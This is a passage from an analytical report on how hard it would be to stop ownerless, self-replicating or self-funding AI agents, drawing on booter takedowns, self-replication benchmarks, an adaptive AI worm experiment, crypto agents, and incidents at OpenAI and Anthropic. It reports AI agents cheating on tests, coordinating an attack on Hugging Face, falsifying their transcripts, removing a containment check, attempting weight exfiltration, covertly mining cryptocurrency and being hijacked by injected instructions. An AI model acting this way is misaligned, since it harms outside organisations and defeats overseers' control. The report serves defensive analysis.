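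Differences between countries lend some support to a causal link. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

Customers moving to other booters is a harder problem. To track this, the researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers. After the FBI operation, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market. From March 2019, the published totals grew while the number of attacks the decoys detected stayed roughly flat. The researchers think booters were switching to attacks that the decoys can't detect, which would explain some of the apparent long-term improvement.

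*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same FBI operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two network providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon back at a new address. Collier and colleagues say this study found a smaller effect, possibly because it did not adjust for the season. Attacks usually rise around Christmas, so a count that stays level in December is below normal.

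### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and police arrested seven people. The FBI seized another 13 in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned the people who registered.

Vu and colleagues measured the results with four sources: two networks of decoys, attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own totals. They found that the first wave reduced attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. The second had no significant effect. They also estimated the change over Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Converting their coefficients to percentages gives:

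| Source | December 2022, with takedown | Christmas 2021, without |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, reflected-type attacks | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much in the year without a takedown as in the year with one. The data cover only two Christmases, so the model has little data for estimating a normal one. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound on the effect of the takedown alone.

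The seizures did hurt the booters. Of the 48 seized in the first wave, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours, but their new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Total attacks recovered while visits to the seized booters' new sites stayed low, so customers had probably found other services or methods.

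### Deterrence needs someone to deter

Booters have living operators who respond to incentives. Two of the operators who quit after the first wave openly tried to sell their source code or find freelance work. Someone wrote in the booters' chat channels that the business was risky and unsustainable because more police action was coming. These studies measure how operators react to the threat of punishment and how quickly others replace them, so they provide little evidence about code that has no operator and can't be deterred.

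The seized sites provided an example of unattended code. Some booters let customers' programs order attacks automatically, and Vu and colleagues logged the orders that arrived after the seizures. Orders fell by about 80% within a week, presumably because most customers noticed that the service had gone. But months later, one customer's program sent about 500 orders a day for six weeks, although the seized site could no longer carry them out. The seizure stopped those attacks by removing a service the program needed, even though nobody seems to have read the warning.

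Tornado Cash falls between a booter and an abandoned worm like Conficker in how exposed it is to law enforcement. Nobody could switch off Tornado Cash's pools, but they were useful only if people deposited money, and the threat of prosecution could deter them. Conficker had no customers to deter. A self-funding AI agent would be more exposed than Conficker if its income came from customers who feared a penalty, and less exposed if it could earn money from people who didn't know they were dealing with it.

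## Laboratory experiments with AI that copies itself

An AI agent that steals computing power does not need customers' money to pay for it, so scaring customers away would not stop the agent. In 2026, two research teams tested whether current models could break into other machines and run copies of an AI system there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had already measured many of the separate skills involved, including those an agent would need to rent computers instead of stealing access to them.

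### One skill at a time

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides self-replication into four capabilities. An agent must obtain its model's parameters, acquire money or computing power, install itself on a new computer, and keep its access to that computer without humans regaining control. AISI tests each capability separately, using 20 families of tasks in simulated settings.

The best of the first models tested scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would pass about half the time. Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but all failed a simulated identity check like those banks use. The *RepliBench* paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat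 of self-replication.

AI models improved quickly at tasks related to copying themselves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows results on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. Models were still weak at installing copies and keeping access to the new machines, and AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself, or that it would try.

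A real agent would have to complete the stages in order. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four, it would get through all of them only 13% of the time. But some agents can skip stages. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its own parameters, and an agent that breaks into computers doesn't need to pay for them or pass an identity check.

### From break-in to working copy

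Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence from break-in to working copy at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California. They gave an agent the address of a server running a website with one deliberately planted security flaw that was easy to exploit. The agent was told to break in and install a complete AI system, meaning a model's parameters and the software needed to run the model as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

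| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
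| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen results measure self-copying. The parameters of Claude and GPT stay on their developers' servers, so those models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could install another company's model.

Claude improved by getting better at installing its copies, since breaking in was already easy. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse, and produced 29 working copies. AISI had found models weak at installing copies in mid-2025, but Opus 4.6, released the following February, could do it fairly reliably, at least against easy targets.

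Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4 and runs on a single GPU (the type of processor used for AI), which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. The comparison somewhat favors Qwen, because the smaller model had less data to copy and its agents could pass the installation to a second agent that started afresh. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

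Refusals prevented many copies, but not reliably. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, which lowered its success rate across all runs to 15%. Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse in any of 114 runs against a second target, but it refused in 78% of 421 runs against a third. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

Air and colleagues then checked whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against the second target in 9% of the runs in which it did not refuse when it started from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, and in 6% when it started from the next machine in the chain. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, with no human help after the first instruction. The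 researchers had prepared each target and arranged for each copy to find the next one. Because the demonstration was a single successful chain, it shows that such copying is possible but not how often it succeeds.

For its lineage to grow, a copy that succeeds in 33% of its attempts needs time to make more than three attempts before defenders remove it, while one that succeeds in 6% needs time for about 17. Each copy must also find that many suitable targets, which the experiment did not test.

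### A worm that plans its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by researchers in Toronto and Cambridge, who built a worm around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The worm examines each machine it reaches, works out an attack, and tries another if that one fails. The researchers have not published the model's name or the details needed to rebuild the worm.

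The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, either a documented software flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. The worm started from one machine and ran for seven days without human help. They repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest line of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two of the runs. Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* gives the same figure. But that percentage comes from dividing the 23.1 machines taken over by the 31.3 weaknesses found. The worm took over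 70% of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 62%.

Only 44% of individual attacks gave the worm full control of a machine. In two thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. Other copies then tried the same machine again, often with a different approach. Once the worm had control, it copied itself successfully 88% of the time, using installation software that the researchers had written for it.

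The worm took about five days to reach half the network, an average of roughly seven hours per new machine. Code-Red took about 20 minutes to find a new victim. An AI worm is slower because it queries its model hundreds of times for each target. Faster models and hardware would reduce this delay.

The number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, whereas the epidemic model predicts accelerating growth. This may be because new copies added no computing power. The researchers used a shared pool of GPUs for all of the worm's planning so that they could run several networks at once. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine's own GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

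### What an adaptive worm changes for containment

WannaCry relied on a flaw that one patch could close, whereas no single patch protects a network from a worm that looks for whatever weakness each machine has. Patching still protects individual machines, but defenders have to fix every weakness the worm could find. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* adds that after defenders repair one flaw, the worm can return to the same machine through another.

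Defenders may also have less time to install new patches. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm used published information about these flaws to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts. WannaCry spread months after Microsoft released a patch, but an adaptive worm could start using a new flaw within days of its announcement.

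AI companies also cannot cut off the worm's model, because the worm has no account to suspend. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at these companies would not help stop it. The owners of the infected machines pay for its computing, so it would not face the economic frictions that might bankrupt a self-funding agent.

Police seized Emotet's command servers, but this worm has none. Copies share what they learn, and the survivors can reinfect a machine that somebody has cleaned. However, devices too small to run the model send their questions to infected machines with GPUs, and only five of the 33 machines were meant to have one. If defenders cut the worm off from every GPU it could use, including any outside the network, the remaining copies could no longer plan attacks. The main runs could not test this defence, because the shared pool did the planning whichever machines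 were infected. Guan and colleagues claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm, but the need for GPUs means this can't be true of every subset.

GPU machines are therefore a possible chokepoint. They are expensive, and their owners have reason to notice when something else is using them. But defenders would have to find nearly all the infected ones, because even one left running could still plan attacks for other copies, though more slowly.

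### Would it work on a real network?

The test machines kept ordinary logs but had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody tried to remove the worm. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case.

The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. It left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for, such as unusual network connections and the same stolen passwords turning up on several machines. They warn that an attacker could use the same model to plan how to avoid detection.

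The share of vulnerable machines was also unrealistically high. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on each of the others, the average gap between new infections would grow from seven hours to about three days. That might still be fast enough to spread before being detected, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. However, that figure mostly reflects intruders who were trying to hide, so a worm this conspicuous would probably be detected sooner.

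Air and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their experiment. Their targets had no defences and exposed login details in a way that real websites rarely do. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and they expect that the main obstacle would be finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable.

Security professionals have made similar criticisms. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks have old systems, inconsistent settings and security software, which make it harder for a worm to spread.

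The researchers reply partly that the weaknesses were realistic even if the network wasn't. Guan and colleagues chose the weaknesses for their experiment from established lists of flaws and techniques, including flaws that attackers are known to use. The worm's main problem was faulty code, and they expect better models to make fewer coding errors. Air and colleagues had not tuned their software or trained any model for the task, so a determined attacker could probably improve on their success rates.

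A messy network can help a worm as well as hinder it. Conficker survived for years on old, unpatched systems, which would suit an adaptive worm too. These systems rarely have GPUs, but the worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment does not need one on every machine.

Some of the researchers' public statements go well beyond their results. Nicolas Papernot, the senior researcher on the worm study, told Engadget that "no system is immune to this threat". The experiment can't support this, since every machine had a planted weakness and the worm could use only known flaws. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, has said we are rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers, but his team's longest chain was three copies on machines the researchers had prepared.

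The critics are probably right that a similar worm would spread more slowly and less widely in a well-monitored company, but they have less reason to be confident about poorly monitored ones. Neither experiment tested whether copies would last for months, which matters most for ownerless software. The worm ran for a week without opposition, and Air and colleagues stopped their chain after the third copy.

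### Who would start it

In both experiments people told the AI to spread, so the results show what it can do when instructed. AISI has seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously in its tests, but other researchers have seen attempts in contrived conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model tried to copy its parameters out of its developer's control in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the comparison group.

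A person could release such a worm on purpose even if no model has developed this tendency. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI escaping by itself. Horwitz similarly expects attackers to begin by using AI for parts of an attack.

Air and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic removed self-replication from the capabilities that trigger a higher level of safeguards under its safety rules. They also report that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Neither company's rules would cover the Qwen models, which another company makes.

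### Countermeasures

Guan and colleagues propose using similar AI agents to search an organisation's own network for weaknesses before an attacker does. Finding weaknesses helps only if staff can fix them in time, so the researchers also want automated ways to check that a patch works and forecasts of how long patches will take. Removing unnecessary software would leave fewer flaws to find.

Other measures would slow a worm that has already got in. A company can divide its network into small segments, so that an infected machine can reach only a few others. It can also verify who is making each access request, even from inside the network. Both practices are established, but the worm experiment did not measure how well they work. Dividing the network resembles the isolation that Cohen discussed in 1987 and has the same drawback.

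Detection systems could look for the behaviour of autonomous agents instead of a fixed piece of code. Air and colleagues list possible signs such as very large file transfers, unusual GPU use and new model servers. Many companies do these things legitimately, though, and the agents in the experiment varied how they transferred and set up the copies. A large transfer to a machine that has never run AI models would be more suspicious than the same transfer inside an AI company.

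Guan and colleagues recommend that governments test open-weight models together with the software that turns them into agents. Earlier evaluators had judged small models too weak to be a serious threat, partly because they gave the models little supporting software. The team also wants independent experts to review the containment plans for experiments like theirs, including how to shut down a worm.

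### Enforcing limits from outside

During the tests, the worm sometimes changed its own code, without being instructed to, after an attack or a copying attempt failed. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes how the worm rewrote a list of blocked internet addresses in its own program. In another case, copies kept crashing because of a bug in a check for virtual machines, which was apparently part of the system for keeping the worm in the lab. The worm removed the check from the target machine and tried again successfully.

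The worm removed the check because it was preventing the worm from finishing its task, and the worm had enough control of the machine to do so. This did not require any wish to escape. Guan and colleagues therefore did not treat any protection inside an infected machine as a security boundary, and adopted the rule that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach."

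The researchers used the host computers that ran the virtual machines to contain the worm. The hosts blocked outgoing traffic by default and supplied stored copies of software packages, so the worm appeared to have internet access when it didn't. Further controls blocked routes out of the laboratory's servers, and a separate service had to approve each launch, to prevent anyone from accidentally running the worm elsewhere. Other programs continuously checked these protections and restored any that failed. The researchers also inspected the machines directly to confirm which ones the worm had taken over, because they did not trust its logs.

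The same rule applies to less hostile agents. An agent that can edit its own code can delete a spending limit written there, but it can't as easily change a limit that its bank enforces. The outside system must also be secure. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos escaped from a restricted test environment.

Outside a laboratory, no single party controls all the machines that an agent might reach. The researchers could contain the worm because they owned the whole test network. If it had spread to strangers' computers, the only limits on it would have been those that other people chose to enforce, such as a network operator blocking its traffic or a hosting company switching off an infected server.

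## Observations of AI agents in use

AI agents with their own money have been operating on the open internet since 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that its agents had broken into other organisations' computers. All of these agents had a developer or operator whom the authorities could have found in a day. They are still useful evidence about ownerless software, because we can ask what would have happened to each agent if its developer or operator had disappeared.

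### Truth Terminal

In June 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist who works with AI, gave a chatbot called Truth Terminal its own X account as a piece of performance art. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes how the chatbot asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its fans then launched a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion that December. Truth Terminal owned only a small share of GOAT. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that its promotion of GOAT raised the value of the tokens in its wallet to over $1 million.

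Investors in such tokens often worry that a human founder will sell everything and disappear. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust agents that hold their own keys because no human can sell off the tokens. Developers can therefore attract money by giving up control of an agent, or by appearing to. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on Tornado Cash gave developers of smart contracts a similar incentive.

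Ayrey, by contrast, considered setting up a charitable trust once Truth Terminal controlled a fortune. The trust would hold its assets, and a board of trustees would guide its development. Hu and colleagues point out that this requires the creator's cooperation, and that a developer who wanted an agent to go rogue would not set up such a trust.

### Births and deaths at Spore.fun

Spore.fun was a more serious attempt to remove people from the process. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing on sealed processors, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issues its own token, promotes it on X and uses the proceeds to rent processor time. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates a child with slightly altered settings, such as how often it posts. If the token doesn't reach that value by a deadline, for example 14 days, the agent is supposed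 to shut itself down. Phala advertises that the agents "evolve without human intervention".

To see how this worked in practice, Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, collected 17,214 posts that the first agent made between January and April 2025, traced the agents' blockchain transactions, and interviewed two of the core developers. The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 descendants were dead, but the first agent was still running.

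In the epidemic model's terms, the lineage started above the threshold and then fell below it. Adam and Eve's generation averaged three children per agent, the next averaged 0.67, and the one after that averaged 0.25. This decline required no action by police or hosting companies, because the agents depended on speculative demand for new tokens and that demand ran out.

Traders known as snipers also exploited the agents. They used programs to watch the wallets that funded each child agent, and bought the child's tokens as soon as they went on sale. This left little for ordinary buyers and ruined the first launches. The developers hastily wrote a fix that spread the money over seven possible launches and chose the one snipers had affected least, but legitimate buyers complained. A later version started several tokens, abandoned any with suspicious early trading, and announced a token's address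 only when its buyers looked genuine.

Hu and Rong consider these repairs crucial to the survival of later generations, so the agents needed human help within weeks of their release. A lineage without an owner would have had to solve the problem itself, which requires the kind of self-modification that Qu and colleagues assign only to their highest level.

### Steering an agent without its keys

The agents at Spore.fun stored the replies they received on X and drew on them when writing new posts. People discovered they could repeat an insult until an agent started using it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that adversaries had mentioned one token so often that an agent came to believe it owned some.

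Marino and Juels describe an attacker who made money by slipping instructions to AIxbt, a popular agent with its own Ether, and getting it to send away $100,000 worth.

An abandoned worm like Conficker accepts orders only from someone with the right cryptographic key, but anyone can influence an agent that reads public messages, however well its keys are protected. An abandoned agent is therefore easier to hijack. Defenders might also be able to stop one by sending it a message, as they could with PlugX's self-deletion command, but telling a language model to stop is much less reliable than sending a command that a program always obeys.

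An agent's behavior can also drift without an attacker. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after about two weeks of different conversations, Adam posted that he did not want his descendants to have features for interacting with humans, while Eve welcomed suggestions from people. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of language models, and see no sign of conscious intent. Hu and Fangting expect this kind of drift to become a problem when an owner dies, because nobody will be checking whether the agent still does what its owner wanted.

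### What sealed hardware prevents

Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will, according to Hu and Rong. They had also set the server to automatically stop running any agent whose token fell in value for two weeks. Some writers have nevertheless taken Spore.fun as proof that unstoppable agents already exist. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) uses it as an example of agents that run "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

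A sealed processor protects a program's keys and instructions, but it can't force the machine's owner to leave the machine switched on. Allen and colleagues distinguish confidentiality, integrity and availability, and present availability as a particular strength of blockchains, which keep running if some of their computers drop out. An agent on a single sealed machine lacks that protection, so it needs a copy somewhere else to survive a shutdown.

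Someone may also still control a sealed agent. A developer of fully sealed agents told Hu and colleagues that his team could not open its agent's email or X account. But he also said the team offers a system in which one person, a group or a vote of token holders controls updates and execution. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes another agent, tee_hee_he, which generated the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet inside a sealed Intel processor. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release let the developers recover the credentials afterwards.

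Even agents with no kill switch depend on services that can cut them off. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from anyone who uses its API. Since April 2025, its rules have also allowed it to suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. A suspension would be disastrous for an agent that depends on promoting a token. One person Hu and colleagues interviewed said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". He made an exception for agents whose logic is entirely in smart contracts, because they would be hard to stop without pausing the whole blockchain.

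These interviews covered only 13 people, mostly developers and founders whom the researchers recruited directly or through referrals. People who build such agents have a reason to exaggerate how independent the agents are, so they are fairly credible when they describe the limits of that independence.

Stopping an agent for good may be harder than stopping it once. A developer at a cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down irreversibly. Somebody may have kept a copy. This would matter to a court that wanted evidence that an operator had destroyed an agent as ordered.

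### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they had no wallets and no plan to survive. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what went wrong.

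According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible and started looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board on 8 July. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and on 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents on the board in the thousands, but METR's lower figure comes from the messages themselves.

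The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. This is evidence that agents will break into outside systems to finish a task, but not that they wanted to escape or keep running.

Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on the board fell sharply towards the end of the next day. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended together. A fixed time limit for each run is an unlikely explanation, because two batches that started at different times stopped at the same time.

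OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents, so it does not appear to have ended those runs in response. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. The episode continued after the attack declined, with a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July and left out that compromise.

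Stopping individual agents would have achieved little during the attack, because new agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found the board, read what earlier ones had learned and joined in. The agent that started the board also had a designated successor, which handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The group resembled the self-copying lineages that Qu and colleagues describe, except that OpenAI's experiment supplied the new members. OpenAI could therefore cut off the supply of new agents, which nobody could do with a worm that copies itself onto stolen machines.

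The investigation would be hard to repeat for an ownerless agent. With no operator, there might be no transcripts at all. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to analyse them. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained a successful falsification, though always on a small scale.

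### Anthropic's evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic can stop running Mythos 5 at any time, but that doesn't remove a package the model has made from computers that have already installed it. A company with complete control over an agent can still lose control of something the agent has made. That software could end up with no owner even though the agent still has one, and defenders would have to clean it up as they would an ordinary worm.

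The package also helps show whether any of these agents escaped to computers outside their developers' control. The model wrote the software that ran on the 15 systems, but that software was far from a working copy of the model. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents reached outside machines while running in OpenAI's test environments. Phala's team built Spore.fun's agents, which ran on Phala's network.

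### Who stopped the agents

| Case | Who could be reached | What stopped it | How long it took | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, its creator | No shutdown; Ayrey considered appointing trustees | Does not apply | Its wallet, and a token launched by fans |
| Spore.fun's 13 descendants | Tong and the Phala team | Market pressure, under rules that shut down failing agents | Less than five months for all 13 | Their tokens, and the first agent |
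| Spore.fun's first agent | Tong and the Phala team | Still running in May 2025 | Does not apply | A wallet worth about $114,000 |
| tee_hee_he | Its developers | A timed release ended the developers' lockout | A period set in advance | Its X account and wallet |
| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Many runs ended on 12 July for an unknown reason | About a day after the attack began | More than 70,000 messages and files |
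| Anthropic's agents | Anthropic | Anthropic controlled access to the models | Tests went back to April; disclosure came on 30 July | A package that had run on 15 systems |

If its operators had vanished, Spore.fun's automatic rule would still have stopped agents whose tokens were losing value. It would not have stopped a successful agent, however much harm the agent was doing. Truth Terminal had no comparable rule to end it if Ayrey died, though it would still have needed an account on X and someone to pay for its computing.

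Hu and colleagues describe decentralised agents as having no kill switch by default, which makes Spore.fun's two switches an exception. A developer who adds a kill switch may lose customers who wanted an agent that nobody controls. One developer in their study thought his team was legally responsible for whatever its agent did because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though the team had not launched a certain token.

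### Whether agents can pay their way

The best evidence that agents cannot support themselves through work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as game development and architectural design. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Manus, one of the leading agents, completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard.

An agent with that success rate needs 40 attempts for each job it completes. If a job pays $200, the agent makes money only if each attempt costs less than $5. Cheap models could cost that little, but few freelance sites would tolerate a worker that fails 39 of every 40 customers. The agent could do better by choosing narrower tasks such as writing code, where agents are much stronger, according to Qu and colleagues.

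The score is also from 2025, which makes it a poor guide to what agents can earn now. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, newer Claude models were far better than older ones at installing AI systems on other machines, though freelance work is a different skill and may have improved more slowly.

A few reports describe agents earning actual income. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also cite a system based on the model MiniMax M2.5 that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. These figures come from different systems, but an agent with that income and that cost would have about $32 left after a week. Popular agent software such as OpenClaw can cost far more to run, and a week is too short to show that readers or advertisers would keep paying.

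The agents that became rich did so through gifts and speculation. At $1 an hour, Andreessen's $50,000 would keep an agent running for nearly six years. The $114,000 in the wallet of Spore.fun's first agent would last 13 years at face value, but the agent might get much less, because selling a large holding of a thinly traded token lowers its price.

People usually judge whether an agent can fund itself by whether its income covers its costs, but an agent with enough savings can run for years without earning anything. An operator who wanted an agent to outlive him could leave it money. Such an agent would persist but lack the surplus it needs to pay for copies of itself. Evidence that agents are bad at freelance work is therefore a better reason to doubt that agents will multiply than to doubt that a single agent can last a long time.

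Agents can also have trouble keeping their money. Marino and Juels describe how Lobstar Wilde, an agent built on OpenClaw, mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Blockchain payments can't be reversed, and no bank checks suspicious ones before they go through. If an agent had a 10% chance each year of losing everything through a mistake or an attack, it would have about a one in four chance of still having its savings after 13 years.

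An agent might also take resources without paying, as the laboratory worms did. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Marino and Juels treat this as an early sign of a wider danger, which is that an agent may seek money even if its developer never mentioned it, because money is useful for almost any goal.

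### Where a solvent agent can be refused

An agent with money still needs someone willing to sell to it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* points out that services such as Venice.ai already sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. This argument is stronger than the paper's claim about Spore.fun, because an agent that can pay anonymously for its model doesn't need a bank or a named sponsor.

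Getting paid is harder. Allen and colleagues say that cryptocurrency is not widely used for payments, so an agent that accepts only cryptocurrency gives up most customers. Freelance sites and banks often require proof of identity, and all the models AISI tested for *RepliBench* failed a simulated identity check.

Marino and Juels see the best opportunities for control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. Exchanges can demand identification, and the companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze or confiscate them. An agent could try to avoid these controls by choosing an exchange with lax rules or sending its money through a mixer. If it earns cryptocurrency and spends it directly on computing, it may never need an exchange. The sellers of computing then become the most important point of control, but a seller with anonymous customers cannot tell whether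 one of them is an ownerless agent.

### Which agents come to public attention

None of the agents described here was ownerless, but this is weak evidence that ownerless agents are rare, because these agents were easy to learn about. Truth Terminal and Spore.fun's agents had to advertise themselves to make money, Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked, and Anthropic reported its own models' break-ins. An abandoned agent that paid its bills and did no obvious damage might go unnoticed, since it would have no operator to announce it and no victim to complain.

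Public blockchains only partly solve this problem, because anyone can see an agent's payments but the addresses have no names attached. Marino and Juels warn that investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent or a human controls an address. For example, an agent that trades tokens after its owner's death could look exactly like a human trader.

Evidence about the laboratories has a different bias, because it depends on what they choose to share. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information. METR says it took no payment and that, beyond the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions about drafting and redactions.

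METR has since called for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says investigators would need access that includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. They would also search training data for similar incidents, which could reveal break-ins that victims hadn't noticed and companies hadn't reported.

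## Proposals to keep a responsible person attached to each agent

OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the agents' requests had carried an identifier naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company on the first day. Identifiers are the simplest of several proposals for keeping someone responsible for each AI agent. Other proposals would set money aside for victims, pass agents on to heirs, or allow lawsuits against the agents themselves.

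### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a unique identifier to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's continuous session with the system. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An instance's identifier would link to the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, would issue the identifier and could include its own name. Chan and colleagues would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps let only government authorities see it.

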